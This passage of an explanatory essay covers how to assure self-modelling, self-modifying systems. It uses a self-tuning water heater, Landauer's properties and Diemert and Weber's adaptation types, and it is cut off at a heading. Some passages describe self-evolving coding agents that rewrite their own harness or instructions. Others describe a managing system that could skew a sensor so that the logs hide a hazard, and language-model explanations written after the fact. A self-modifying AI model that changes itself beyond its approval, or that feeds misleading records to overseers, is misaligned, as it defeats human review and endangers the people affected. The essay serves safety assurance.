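# Making self-modelling, self-modifying systems predictable enough for high-stakes use

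## What a self-modelling system is and why its behaviour is hard to predict

A self-modelling system is a computing system that represents its own structure, state or behaviour and uses that representation to control what it does. Many such systems change themselves while they run. A mobile robot may correct its estimate of its own turning circle and then steer differently, and a coding agent built on a language model may rewrite its stored instructions after a failed repair. Engineers want this ability for places and tasks that nobody can fully describe in advance. This complicates approval, because the version running next month may differ from the version that passed the tests.

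### The origin of the question

Christopher Landauer, a computer scientist who has worked on reflective software since the 1990s, raised the question of what would make such systems fit for difficult uses in *Autonomous Computational Partners* (Landauer, 2024), a paper for a 2023 conference. He had in mind machines in remote, hazardous or hostile surroundings. Their operators may be unable to reach them in time, so the machines must choose their own actions and adaptations, and sometimes revise their original goals. Landauer listed properties, including predictability, that he thought sufficient to make a system's behaviour "more amenable to difficult applications". By predictability he meant that people can know what the system is likely to do. The paper is a design argument and reports no trial of a system with these properties.

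*Self-aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bellman, Landauer and colleagues, 2020) discusses machines in which computers control physical processes. Two of its cases show what "difficult" can mean. One is NASA's Curiosity rover. A radio signal takes between 4 and 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody can steer the rover around a hazard as it appears. NASA still keeps it under tight control, and it can pursue only limited kinds of unexpected observation. The other is an insulin pump worn on a patient's body. It does one simple job with very little computing power, but it can endanger the patient's life by switching itself off.

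### Reflection and the three grades

Self-modelling and self-modification depend on computational reflection. Maes's classic *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987) defines this as computation about a system's own computation, with the possibility of affecting it. Ordinary software already does a little of this, for example when it keeps performance statistics or traces its own steps to help a programmer find a bug. Landauer's later definition is stricter, requiring effective access to all of the system's internal processes so that the system can both study and change them.

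Maes's definition depends on what she called a causal connection. A program that steers a robot arm holds numbers for the arm's position. The numbers change when somebody pushes the arm, and the arm moves when the program changes the numbers. A reflective system is linked to its data about itself in the same way, so those data change when the system changes, and editing them changes the system.

A self-model can be modest. Bellman (2016), in *Organizer's Corner*, described a fleet of toy robot cars at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, that played tag and follow-the-leader. The cars differed by design in their sensors, speed and turning ability. Their developers supplied a template of parameters, and each car filled in its own values, such as its turning ratio or speed uphill, then adjusted its playing strategy to match. Bellman reported that even the human developers found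 it hard to choose the right parameters, and that some facts about a car emerged only when someone observed it from outside.

Landauer and Bellman, in *System Development at Run Time*, separate three grades of system:

- A **self-aware** system can use models of its own behaviour.
- A **self-adaptive** system can use those models to change that behaviour.
- A **self-modelling** system also produces its behaviour by interpreting those models.

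"Self-aware" here implies nothing about consciousness. The last grade, the strict kind of self-modelling system, is unusual because the system's model of itself is the code it runs, so changing the model changes what the system does. Most software that keeps a model of itself runs its ordinary code alongside the model. Landauer and Bellman built strictly self-modelling systems with Wrappings, their own integration framework.

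Other work, some of it by the same people, uses these terms more loosely. In the workshop slides *Self-Aware Systems NEED Models at Run-Time*, Landauer (2016) treats "self-aware" as including "self-adaptive" and puts both under "reflective". Research on self-adaptive software commonly calls any system self-adaptive if it adjusts itself to changes in its surroundings, its own state or its goals, whether or not it predicts its own behaviour. "Self-modelling" also has a wide sense, which covers every system that keeps a self-model, as well as Landauer and Bellman's strict sense.

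The strict design is attractive for predictability because, as Maes pointed out, a system's representation of itself cannot drift apart from its implementation when the two are the same thing. But a self-model that describes the software perfectly can still be a poor forecast of what the software will bring about. Suppose a heater runs by interpreting a model in which full power warms the water by two degrees a second. The heater's behaviour depends on that figure, so the model describes the program accurately. If limescale has coated the heating element, however, the water will warm more slowly than the model predicts. In the strict design, a wrong model leads directly to wrong action, and Landauer counts bad models among the problems that designers can mitigate but never solve.

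### The managing system and its loop

Most self-adaptive systems have a more conservative design, in which one part does the job and another supervises it. This design goes back to Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess's *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). They worked at IBM, which feared that corporate computer systems would soon be too complicated for people to install and tune. They proposed giving each component an "autonomic manager" that would monitor the component and its surroundings, analyse the data, and make and carry out plans.

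Researchers now distinguish the managed system, which acts in the world, from the managing system, which monitors and changes it. The managing system usually runs a loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge). *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still takes this loop as the reference design. It surveys proposals for using language models and other generative models in every part of the loop, from parsing logs in the monitor to having several model agents with different roles debate a plan.

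Landauer and Bellman object to the arrangement. They argue that the supervising loop is added from outside and usually cannot analyse itself, so a large part of the system can never adapt. This is a fair point about flexibility, but for safety the limitation looks more like an advantage, because test results for a fixed part stay valid. Kephart and Chess themselves expected the boundary between manager and managed element to fade, and perhaps disappear, as the technology matured.

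### A water heater that retunes itself

In *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber (2022) illustrate these ideas with an imaginary water heater. It warms water in a tank to a temperature chosen by an operator, called the setpoint. Water flows in at a varying temperature and rate, and flows out at the same rate, so the tank never overflows.

The managed system consists of the tank, a heating element and a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a very common device in industry. A PID controller repeatedly measures the error, meaning the gap between the setpoint and the actual temperature, and sets the heating power by a weighted sum:

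power = P × (error now) + I × (error accumulated so far) + D × (rate at which the error is changing)

The three weights P, I and D are the controller's gains. Larger gains generally heat the water faster but make the temperature more likely to shoot past the setpoint before settling.

The managing system adjusts the gains. Its goal is for the outflow to reach a raised setpoint in less than 60 seconds. Suppose the operator raises the setpoint from 60 °C to 75 °C and the water takes 80 seconds to get there. The monitor records the temperatures and updates its models of the heater and the incoming water, which it keeps in the shared knowledge. The analyser finds that 80 seconds misses the goal and generates candidate sets of gains. Each candidate is an adaptation option, a configuration that the heater could switch to. The planner picks the best option and works out how to switch to it, and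 the executor installs the new gains.

Diemert and Weber define the heater as being in a hazardous state when the outflowing water exceeds 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. With the setpoint at 85 °C, an overshoot that holds the outflow at 91 °C for three seconds is enough. The managing system tends to raise the gains to meet its 60-second speed goal, and higher gains increase overshoot.

A hazard is a system state that, together with the worst surroundings it might meet, leads to an accident, meaning an unplanned event that causes a loss such as an injury. Water running from a tap at 91 °C is a hazard because it would scald a child's hand under the tap, even though it hurts nobody while the basin is empty. Diemert and Weber took both definitions from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The definitions imply that nobody can judge a component's safety in isolation from the rest of the system and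 its environment. For example, the managing system can cause the hazard by choosing the wrong gains, even though it never touches the water.

The operational domain is the range of conditions in which the system is allowed to operate. For the heater, it might be a range of inflow temperatures and flow rates. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers call it a safety case when the argument concerns safety. The heater's assurance case might combine simulations of the controller, measurements from a prototype and an argument that these cover the whole operational domain.

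The example is deliberately simple. Diemert and Weber say that for a real heater they would probably recommend an independent device that cuts the power when the water gets too hot. They leave it out of most of their discussion so that the heater can represent machines where such a device isn't feasible, or where the safety device itself adapts.

### Why neither fixed nor adaptive behaviour is safe by default

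Engineers can forbid adaptation by choosing good gains, testing them thoroughly and locking them, but this works only while conditions resemble those in the tests. At a steady flow, the rise in water temperature equals the heating power divided by the product of the flow rate and the water's heat capacity, so halving the flow doubles the rise for the same power. Gains that suited a fast flow then make the controller react too strongly, and the outflow temperature can overshoot even though nothing in the heater has changed or broken.

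Diemert and Weber make the same point with a parcel-delivery robot that has to find the edges of pavements. Its makers could restrict it to operating in fair weather on a few familiar downtown streets, which would remove much of the uncertainty but also make the robot much less useful. Some uncertainty would still remain, because pavements wear out, builders repair them with new materials, and a city may paint some kerbs red to stop cars from parking. A robot with fixed software might then fail to recognise the boundary between the pavement and the road.

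Engineers routinely ask what happens if a system malfunctions in conditions they anticipated. Bellman and colleagues also ask what happens if it keeps working as designed in conditions nobody anticipated, which designers consider less often. Stopping the system in such conditions is not always safe. A rover that halts and waits for instructions may still be harmed, and a pacemaker that stops because its readings look strange may kill the patient.

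Adaptation undermines the evidence from testing. Suppose engineers simulate a thousand setpoint changes and the outflow never becomes hazardous. Those results apply to one set of gains, and once the managing system installs another set, they describe a controller that is no longer running. They may still be informative if the new gains are close to the old ones, but engineers have to justify relying on them, because a small change in gains can turn a stable controller into an oscillating one. The changes also depend on history. Two identical heaters, one in a cold town and one in a warm city, may leave the factory with the same test certificate and have quite different gains by spring.

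To predict the heater's behaviour, an engineer has to predict the water supply, how the managing system will model that supply, which gains the system will choose in response, and what those gains will do. An error at any step carries forward, because the managing system chooses its next gains from temperatures that its current gains helped produce. Established verification methods have trouble with this because, as Bellman and colleagues explain, they check behaviour against models defined beforehand, whereas a self-aware system has to relearn its models as it runs. Landauer's rule of thumb is that more flexibility usually makes assurance harder to guarantee.

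*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys programming agents, built on language models, that use their own experience to modify themselves. Some change only their stored notes, skills and tools. Others rewrite the control code around the language model, and some retrain the model's parameters. The deeper the change, the more later decisions it can influence, and the harder it is to undo or to identify as the source of a fault. Few of these agents are self-modelling in Landauer and Bellman's strict sense, but they are hard to test for the same reason. A passing test is evidence that the program the agent has just written works under the tested conditions, but it gives little indication of how the altered agent will handle its next task.

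Adaptation also does not reliably produce the improvements people want from it. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave self-evolving agents sequences of simulated trading tasks. The agents had five chances in each sequence to update their stored memories, skills or workflow rules, while the underlying language model stayed fixed. In some sequences, a market relation held for three tasks and then changed for the last two. The researchers froze copies of the agents along the way and tested them on unseen tasks that followed the new relation. No method adapted reliably. A simple form of memory gained the most over the two updates after the change, improving its score by 0.716 more than an agent that stored nothing. But it scored 0.460 below that agent on new tasks resembling those it had already met.

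Other sequences tested whether agents kept an old skill while learning unrelated ones. On average, eight of the nine methods lost less than the agent that stored nothing, whose scores also varied from run to run. The ninth, SkillOpt, lost only 0.528 more than that agent on average, but 5.204 more in the worst tenth of cases. Trading simulations provide little direct evidence about heaters or pacemakers. Still, a method that usually preserves what it has learned but occasionally loses a great deal is a poor candidate for high-stakes use, and an average score would hardly reveal the problem.

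Whether adaptation makes a device more or less safe depends on how often unforeseen conditions arise, how badly the fixed design copes with them, and how often the adaptation itself goes wrong. Bellman and colleagues do not assume that adaptation always adds risk. For the insulin pump, they suggest a minimal version that keeps the existing controller unchanged and adds a layer of self-monitoring, which looks for unusual patterns and alerts a human. A patient can usually reach a clinic, but the rover's alert may take 24 minutes to reach Earth, and the reply may take as long again.

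## Turning the wanted properties into requirements

Engineers cannot test whether a system is "predictable" until somebody decides what counts as failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence. Landauer's list of properties for autonomous machines includes none of these, but it is a reasonable place to start because it covers most of what people want from such machines.

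### Landauer's list

Landauer wants three properties in any "computational partner", autonomous or not. Predictability means that people know what the system is likely to do, interpretability means that they can follow what it is doing, and explainability means that they can understand why it did one thing and not another. He argues that people need all three to build their own models of the system and plan around it.

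He then adds five more:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification shows that a system conforms to its specification, and validation shows that it does what its users and operators expect. Landauer wants the system to repeat both for itself while it runs, because he thinks specifications are almost always incomplete or ambiguous. They often omit what should happen when hardware wears out.
- **Behavioural constraint management.** The system has a set of guarantees, graded from "must do" to "must not do", and the grades can depend on circumstances. When something fails, its performance should decline gradually and it should alert its operators if it can.
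- **Dynamic efficiency management.** The system adjusts the balance between efficiency and robustness as it runs. Designers may settle a decision in advance to save computing time, but the system can reopen it when conditions change.
- **Continual improvement.** The system looks for deficiencies in its own behaviour, usually by criteria that its designers supply, and repairs or replaces the models responsible.
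- **Representation.** The system can change the terms in which it describes itself and its surroundings.

### The audit trail

An ordinary audit trail records what a system did, when, and sometimes why. Landauer's version also covers the options that the system rejected, the information that counted against them, and what would have followed from choosing them. Suppose the water heater has missed its 60-second goal on the way from 60 °C to 75 °C, and the managing system compares three new sets of gains. With invented figures, the entry might look like this:

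| Option | Forecast time | Forecast peak | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 66 s | 76 °C | Rejected: too slow |
| Medium increase | 54 s | 78 °C | Installed |
| Large increase | 41 s | 83 °C | Rejected: would reach 93 °C if the operator chose 85 °C |

If the heater later scalds somebody, an investigator can compare the forecast peak of 78 °C with the temperatures that followed. The forecasts for the rejected options are harder to check, because nobody ran the heater with those gains. If the model leaves out limescale, those forecasts will be wrong too.

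The recorded reasons can also mislead. A simple managing system can log the numbers it compared, but a language model generates its reasons as text. Pan and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation may be written after the fact and may not reflect what determined the answer. Engineers can partly test for this by replaying the recorded inputs through a copy of the managing system, then changing the input given as the deciding one and checking whether the choice changes.

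Pan and colleagues would also log the system's configuration, any human intervention, and how much the system has been used (its exposure). Exposure matters because three overshoots in ten setpoint changes are far more worrying than three in ten thousand. Landauer and Bellman's Wrappings framework already does part of this logging. According to Bellman and colleagues, it keeps a searchable record of all internal activity, including decisions and the reasons for them.

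Even a perfect record helps only after the event. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel to argue that the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, rather than whether anyone can explain it.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

"What the system is likely to do" could mean at least three things for the heater:

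- **Exact forecast.** An engineer can say which gains the managing system will install next and how much power the element will draw.
- **Bounded behaviour.** An engineer may not know which gains will come next, but can say that the outflow will not exceed 90 °C for more than 2 seconds with any of them.
- **Known failure rate.** The outflow will occasionally become hazardous, and an engineer can say how often.

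Aviation comes closest to demanding exact forecasts. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft systems to be deterministic, which restricts even how designers use a processor's caches and multiple cores. A self-adaptive system can be deterministic too, but its next configuration depends on measurements it has not yet taken.

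Agents built on language models are hard to forecast even when they do not modify themselves. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness turned off where the provider allowed it. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and they often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. The researchers scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that fails every time scores 1, the maximum, because its outcome is easy to forecast.

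*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), which draws its terms from a survey of experts, separates predictability from reliability because failures can themselves be predictable. A system that fails often could therefore still meet a requirement that its failure rate be known. But an average rate may do little to help somebody decide whether to rely on the system today. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars with the same average score of 62.5%. One car's performance depends mainly on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so their owners can choose suitable trips. Two of the others succeed and fail in patterns that no simple rule captures.

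The heater could have a similar hidden problem. Suppose it overshoots dangerously once in a thousand setpoint changes. If only 5% of the changes happen at slow flow, but all the dangerous overshoots do, the failure rate at slow flow is one in fifty.

High-stakes use requires bounded behaviour and evidence that, in every part of the operational domain, the system very rarely violates the bound. For the heater, whether the water scalds anyone depends on its temperature, regardless of which gains produced it. The temperature limit can stay the same while the gains change, so engineers can test every version of the heater against it. More generally, Rushby points out that a weak property may be predictable where a stronger one is not.

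Each bound needs a stated failure rate because testing cannot show that the bound will never fail. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm a failure would cause. Rushby reports that US aviation guidance suggests about one failure per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and one per ten million for the next most serious category. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can make an agent look good when it behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

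Bounds cover only the dangers somebody thought of, whereas an exact forecast might let a reviewer notice something alarming that breaks no stated limit. People working beside a robot arm may also need to know where it will move next. These are good reasons to prefer exact forecasts where they are practical, but requiring them everywhere would rule out most useful adaptation.

### Requirements for the water heater

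The table turns each of Landauer's properties into a requirement, with verification and validation in separate rows. It assumes an operational domain with inflow between 2 °C and 25 °C and a flow of 3 to 12 litres a minute. Apart from Diemert and Weber's temperature limit and speed goal, all the numbers, including the pass marks, are illustrations, not recommendations.

| Property | Requirement | Measure | Illustrative pass mark |
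|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The outflow never exceeds 90 °C for more than 2 seconds, whichever gains are active | Hazardous overshoots in simulated setpoint changes, drawn at random from the operational domain | None in 3,000 |
| Interpretability | An operator can tell from the display which gains are active and whether the heater is changing them | Correct answers from trained operators within 30 seconds | 95% |
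| Explainability | An engineer can reconstruct any change of gains from the audit trail | Logged changes for which a replay gives the same choice and the same rejections | 100 out of 100 |
| Verification | The heater tests new gains against its written limits before installing them | Deliberately unsafe sets of gains that the test rejects | 300 out of 300 |
| Validation | The written limits match what users need | Safety needs that emerge in user trials but are missing from the limits | None unresolved at release |
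| Behavioural constraint management | If the heater cannot meet both limits, it sacrifices speed before temperature and alerts the operator | Trials with unusually cold inflow in which it does both | 200 out of 200 |
| Dynamic efficiency management | The heater switches to cautious gains when the flow becomes unsteady | Time from a sudden change in flow to the switch | Under 3 seconds |
| Continual improvement | Updates make the heater's forecasts more accurate | Average error in forecast peak temperature, on cases kept out of the updates | No increase after any update; 20% lower after ten |
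| Representation | The heater reports any lasting effect that its model cannot explain | Time to a report after engineers fit an element coated with limescale | Under 24 hours |

If the true rate of hazardous overshoots were one in a thousand, the heater would have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without one. A pass is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is lower, at least in the simulation. But with ten setpoint changes a day, that rate would produce dangerously hot water about every hundred days, so a real pass mark would have to be much stricter.

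Some of the requirements leave out much of the original properties. The last row tests whether the heater notices that its model is inadequate, but Landauer also wants it to be able to devise a better description. Interpretability depends on the operators as well as the machine, so a new display or a new group of operators would require a new trial.

Rushby uses "requirement" only for the effect that a system should have on the world, and leaves the means to the specification. He would therefore not call all of these rows requirements. The temperature limit is a requirement, but continual improvement is a means. This distinction stops engineers from treating adaptation as a goal in itself. If a fixed controller can keep the water safe and heat it quickly enough throughout the operational domain, the heater does not need to improve itself.

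### Starting from hazards

Landauer starts with the qualities of a good system, whereas safety engineers usually start with the losses they want to prevent and work backwards. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) adapts a method of Nancy Leveson's to self-adaptive systems. Analysts identify the losses and hazards, then draw the system as a set of control loops. For each control action, they ask whether it could contribute to a hazard if the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Then they work out how each dangerous case could arise and what would prevent it. Unlike earlier methods, which looked for the causes of hazards only in the managed system, this one also covers the managing system.

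The main control action of the heater's managing system is to install new gains. It could install high gains when the setpoint is close to 90 °C, or leave the old gains in place after the flow halves. It could install cautious gains only after an overshoot has begun. It could also lose power after writing two of the three gains, leaving the heater running on an untested mixture. The power failure suggests that all three gains must change together or not at all, a requirement missing from the table. An engineer might not find this requirement by thinking about explainability or continual improvement.

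Diemert and Weber applied the method to three self-adaptive systems from the research literature. Their results indicate that analysts can use it on such systems, but do not show how many hazards it misses.

### Conflicts between the properties

Flexibility makes assurance harder because there are more settings to test. Suppose engineers want 3,000 trials for every set of gains. Ten preset sets would need 30,000 trials. If the managing system can choose any of 100 values for each of the three gains, there are a million possible sets, which would need three billion trials. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover a whole range of gains at once, but without one, most of the options will go untested.

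Aircraft makers have given up flexibility for assurance. Control surfaces such as ailerons must be controlled differently in slow flight after take-off and in fast flight through thin air. According to Rushby, a single adaptive control law could manage the whole flight, but the industry considers such laws insufficiently predictable. Instead, it uses as many as 30 separately certified laws, with complex rules to smooth the transitions between them. Rushby also links adaptive control to the crash of a NASA X-15 rocket plane that killed its pilot. The problem was how the adaptive control behaved after a separate failure, in which one control surface lost 80% of its effectiveness.

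Bellman and colleagues suggest allowing more experimentation in tasks where failure does little harm and less in critical ones. This works only if designers isolate the tasks, so that a failed experiment in one cannot disturb another.

Efficiency conflicts with robustness in the choice of gains. Suppose one set reaches a setpoint of 85 °C in 45 seconds and peaks at 89 °C, while another takes 58 seconds and peaks at 86 °C. Both meet the requirements at the flow that engineers tested. A managing system that minimises heating time will choose the faster set and leave only one degree of margin for a drop in flow.

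Landauer rejects optimisation because it usually takes too long and produces fragile solutions. He wants actions that are "good enough" and come "soon enough". By that standard, 58 seconds is good enough, and the heater can keep the wider margin.

This is sensible for the heater, but it does not justify ruling out optimisation. An optimiser that minimised the peak among all gains meeting the 60-second goal would also choose the slower set, so the mistake is optimising for speed alone. "Good enough" and "soon enough" also need numbers before anyone can test them. If a drop in flow can push the outflow past 90 °C in eight seconds, even ideal gains come too late to prevent it if they arrive after twenty seconds.

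### How the list compares with others

Landauer is certain that the list omits important properties. He calls his descriptions of the underlying processes, such as comparison and abstraction, "notional" at best. He also doubts that researchers will ever agree on these processes, because applications differ so much.

Other lists from research on self-aware and reflective computing, like his, lack measurements. Bellman and colleagues, who include Landauer, name five abilities: self-monitoring, self-modelling, learning, self-analysis and self-reporting. They don't list predictability, which they treat as something designers must balance against continued adaptation. Their three kinds of guarantee are closer to requirements. Designers should show that they have identified the critical failures and avoided or mitigated each one, that the system can put itself into a safe state, and that it can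 always perform its essential functions at some minimum level, which for the heater might be supplying lukewarm water.

*Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) sorts reflective agents into four tiers. Agents in the lowest tier use models of themselves and others to predict what a proposed action would do, and can block it. The second tier adds the ability to learn new models, the third to propose a range of alternatives, and the fourth to re-express the models in new forms, which is close to what Landauer means by representation. The tiers rank agents by how richly they reflect, not by how safe they are. A heater in the lowest tier, which could only veto its own changes, would probably be the easiest to test.

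Rabanser and colleagues show that such properties can be measured. They defined twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and applied them to 15 language models on two sets of tasks, covering general assistance and customer service. To measure robustness to faults, they divided the success rate with deliberately introduced faults by the rate without them. If the heater met its 60-second goal in 95% of normal trials and 76% of trials with a faulty sensor, it would score 0.8. Across 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more, which is a good reason to measure the two separately. The study did not test how the scores would change after an agent modified itself.

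Rabanser and colleagues also define predictability differently from Landauer. They call an agent predictable if its stated confidence matches its results, so that it succeeds in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Landauer's definition concerns what people can know. An agent could meet the first standard and still act in ways nobody expected.

Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change that a self-modifying system keeps as a repair, with its own version number and fresh tests. They also ask whether failures can be detected, stopped and reversed (recoverability) and whether people can audit and constrain the system over time (governability).

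Landauer's list also doesn't specify who may authorise a change. In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) start from an existing definition of a self-reflective system as one that monitors itself and its environment, models both, and sets new goals. They make humans essential to all three steps and give them the final say over changes. They also want a log of the reasoning behind each decision, including any decision that no further expertise is needed. Their example is software that helps people negotiate. A Mars rover facing a sudden hazard could not wait for this kind of approval, but a water heater usually can. The heater's managing system could adjust the gains on its own while a person approved any change to the 90 °C limit, and the delay would do little harm.

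## Deciding what the system may change about itself

The heater may tune its gains, while a person controls the 90 °C limit. A real system can change many more things than these two, and engineers have to decide whether it may change each one before a regulator can know what it is approving.

Industry has traditionally allowed no changes at all. *Sustainability Through Cognition Aware Safety Systems* (2021), a paper on factory machinery, reported that all industrial safety systems so far had static configurations, and that changing one after certification was "not intended and even prohibited". IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, grades safety functions from 1 to 4, with the highest grade for those that must fail least often. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the standard marks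 both dynamic reconfiguration and the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" for grades 2 to 4. They explain that a control system that rearranged itself after a fault would be unpredictable. They think an AI component could still qualify as predictable in a statistical sense, if assessors count its errors against the system's budget for random failures. But that requires a known error rate, which may not stay accurate if the component keeps changing.

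A ban on self-modification is simple to enforce, but a water heater with fixed gains can also scald someone when the flow halves. Engineers can instead decide case by case. They list every change the system can make and classify each by its possible effect on safety. For each change, they then either provide the evidence of safety its class requires or remove the system's ability to make it.

### Listing the changes

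The list can be short even when the system has millions of possible settings. Diemert and Weber use "adaptation" to mean a general description of a change, such as "set P, I and D to any values within these ranges", so the heater needs only one entry for its gains.

Diemert and Weber require engineers to classify every adaptation, including those that look harmless. Their reference diagram for hazard analysis helps engineers find these adaptations. It marks each "effector", a point where the managing system can alter the managed system. Effectors can act on sensors and actuators as well as controllers. The heater's managing system might be able to adjust the temperature sensor or switch off part of the heating element, as well as change the gains. The sensor is easy to overlook. If the managing system makes it read three degrees low, the controller can hold the outflow at 91 °C while every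 record shows 88 °C.

An adaptation is safe only if every option is safe once installed and switching between options is safe too. A heater that loses power after writing two of its three control gains fails the second condition, even if the old and new sets are both harmless, because it is left with a mix of the two.

### The four types

Diemert and Weber sort adaptations into four types. The table gives the criterion for each type and what the safety case must then argue.

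| Type | Criterion | Argued before deployment | Added while the system runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: non-interference | The change cannot affect any safety-critical function | The change does not interfere with those functions | Nothing |
| I: static assurance | Engineers define every option in advance and show that it is safe throughout the operational domain | The system installs only these options, each is safe throughout the domain, and switching is safe | Nothing |
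| II: constrained assurance | Engineers define every option in advance, but each is safe only under stated conditions | The system installs only these options, each is safe under its conditions, and switching is safe | Evidence that the conditions hold, and that the system can cope with a breach or that one is very unlikely |
| III: dynamic assurance | The system can install options that engineers did not define | The change is reasonably safe on the evidence so far, the system's own test of new options is suitable, the system obeys the test and responds to warning signs, and switching is safe | Test results for the chosen option, and continuing data from operation |

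**Type 0.** Suppose the heater has an independent safety monitor that closes a valve and cuts the power within 2 seconds if the outflow exceeds 90 °C. The managing system may install any gains, but the safety case must show that the monitor is reliable and that no adaptation can affect it. If the monitor uses a temperature sensor that the managing system can adjust, adaptations can affect the monitor and the gains are no longer Type 0. Separation can also be physical. Diemert and Weber's delivery robot could adapt its voice interface to local accents without endangering anyone if the interface ran on its own computer and network.

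**Type I.** The managing system chooses among ten preset controllers. Before deployment, engineers use analysis and simulation to show that none of the ten can produce hazardous water anywhere in the operational domain. They also have to consider the 90 possible switches from one preset to another, because two controllers that are stable on their own can behave badly if the system alternates between them quickly. There can be many options, or even infinitely many, as long as a proof covers the whole permitted range.

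The managing system could use machine learning to pick among the ten presets, and the adaptation would still be Type I. A poor choice might heat the water slowly but could not make it dangerous. Diemert and Weber conclude that the type depends on what the learning is allowed to affect, not on whether the system learns. The drawback of Type I is that every preset must be safe in both slow and fast water, so all ten must be fairly cautious.

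The **Type II** heater also has ten presets, but each has its own conditions. It starts with option 1, a very cautious setting that is safe for a wide range of flows and inflow temperatures. Option 9 has large gains and is meant for fast-flowing water colder than 2 °C. (Engineers would have to extend the illustrative domain used for the requirements above, which doesn't include water this cold.) If the heater is in a northern town, its managing system measures the inflow for an extended period. Once a statistical analysis shows with high confidence that the water is consistently cold and fast, the system installs option 9 and records the new conditions and the evidence for them in the safety case.

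The danger is that conditions can change faster than the statistics do. An extra 10 kilowatts of heating eventually raises the outflow temperature by about 12 °C at a flow of 12 litres a minute, but by about 48 °C at 3 litres a minute. If someone half closes a valve, the water could slow in seconds after months of measurements showing that it was always fast, and the evidence that justified installing option 9 wouldn't help. The heater must be able to detect the drop and return to a cautious setting before the water becomes hazardous, or the engineers need good evidence that such drops almost never happen.

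Diemert and Weber's first version of the scheme allowed Type II changes only to narrow the permitted conditions. A heater that had specialised in cold, fast water in January could never have gone back to option 1, its most cautious setting. Diemert and Weber later dropped this rule, so a system can return to an earlier configuration whenever the conditions for it hold. The strict version remains as a special case, Type IIb. The new rule makes more sense for the heater, but it also lets the managing system switch back and forth between settings when the inflow hovers around 2 °C. Landauer and Bellman list this "thrashing" among the problems of run-time adaptation. Engineers now have to cover repeated switching in their safety argument, which they did not have to do under the old rule.

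The factory paper proposes something close to Type II for people as well as water. A machine would normally go into a safe state when someone opened its maintenance gate, but would stay on for trained maintenance staff. Engineers would certify each configuration beforehand, and the machine would select one to suit the operator's skill. Its safety would then depend on identifying the operator correctly.

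In **Type III**, a neural network replaces the PID controller and sets the heating power from current and past readings. The managing system can change the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and even the number and size of its layers. There are far too many possible networks to check in advance, so the managing system runs each candidate through simulated scenarios designed to provoke hazardous behaviour. If a candidate passes, the managing system installs it, adds the results to the safety case and restarts monitoring. If the outflow then spends too long within 5% of the 90 °C limit, for example more than a minute in an hour, the managing system resets the controller.

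Engineers have to vouch for the test that a future network must pass, because the network does not exist yet. Diemert and Weber accept that this leaves real uncertainty. They borrow an approach from self-driving car research, in which developers do thorough but imperfect work before deployment and then watch the system closely.

They suggested that regulators could use the types as another dimension of risk, alongside existing grades of severity. When they proposed the taxonomy, they illustrated it only with their imaginary heater. They acknowledged that it might omit some types of adaptation, that its criteria might be hard to apply, and that its obligations might be too weak to convince anyone or too heavy to meet. Diemert and Weber later made the classification a step in their hazard analysis, which they tried on three systems from the research literature.

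### Accepting the burden or removing the ability

The type depends on the design, so engineers can often move a change to an easier type by giving up some flexibility. This is how the decisions for the heater might look:

| Change | Type as first designed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of routine messages on the display | 0 | Allow, but fix the wording of safety alerts |
| Adjustment of the temperature sensor | III | Remove; a technician recalibrates it |
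| Any of a million sets of gains | III | Replace with ten presets that are safe throughout the domain, making it Type I |
| Large gains for cold, fast water | II | Allow only if the heater can react to a drop in flow in time |
| A neural controller that retrains itself | III | Remove, unless an independent monitor makes it Type 0 |

Self-modification has to bring enough benefit to justify the work it requires, and sometimes it brings none. In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) used a version of the online game RuneScape to test an agent that can rewrite its own harness, the software that surrounds a language model and supplies its tools, instructions and memory. The agent wrote tools to do the repetitive parts of training a character to fight. In one run, it finished the training for $3.71 in model costs, compared with $7.26 and $7.95 for two harnesses without this self-editing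 design. Quests have little in common with one another, and on these the self-editing agent spent an average of $0.28 per quest point over three runs, while the other two spent $0.24 and $0.21. A team whose system handles mostly one-off tasks could therefore take on a heavy burden of proof and end up with a system that costs more to run.

### How deep a change goes

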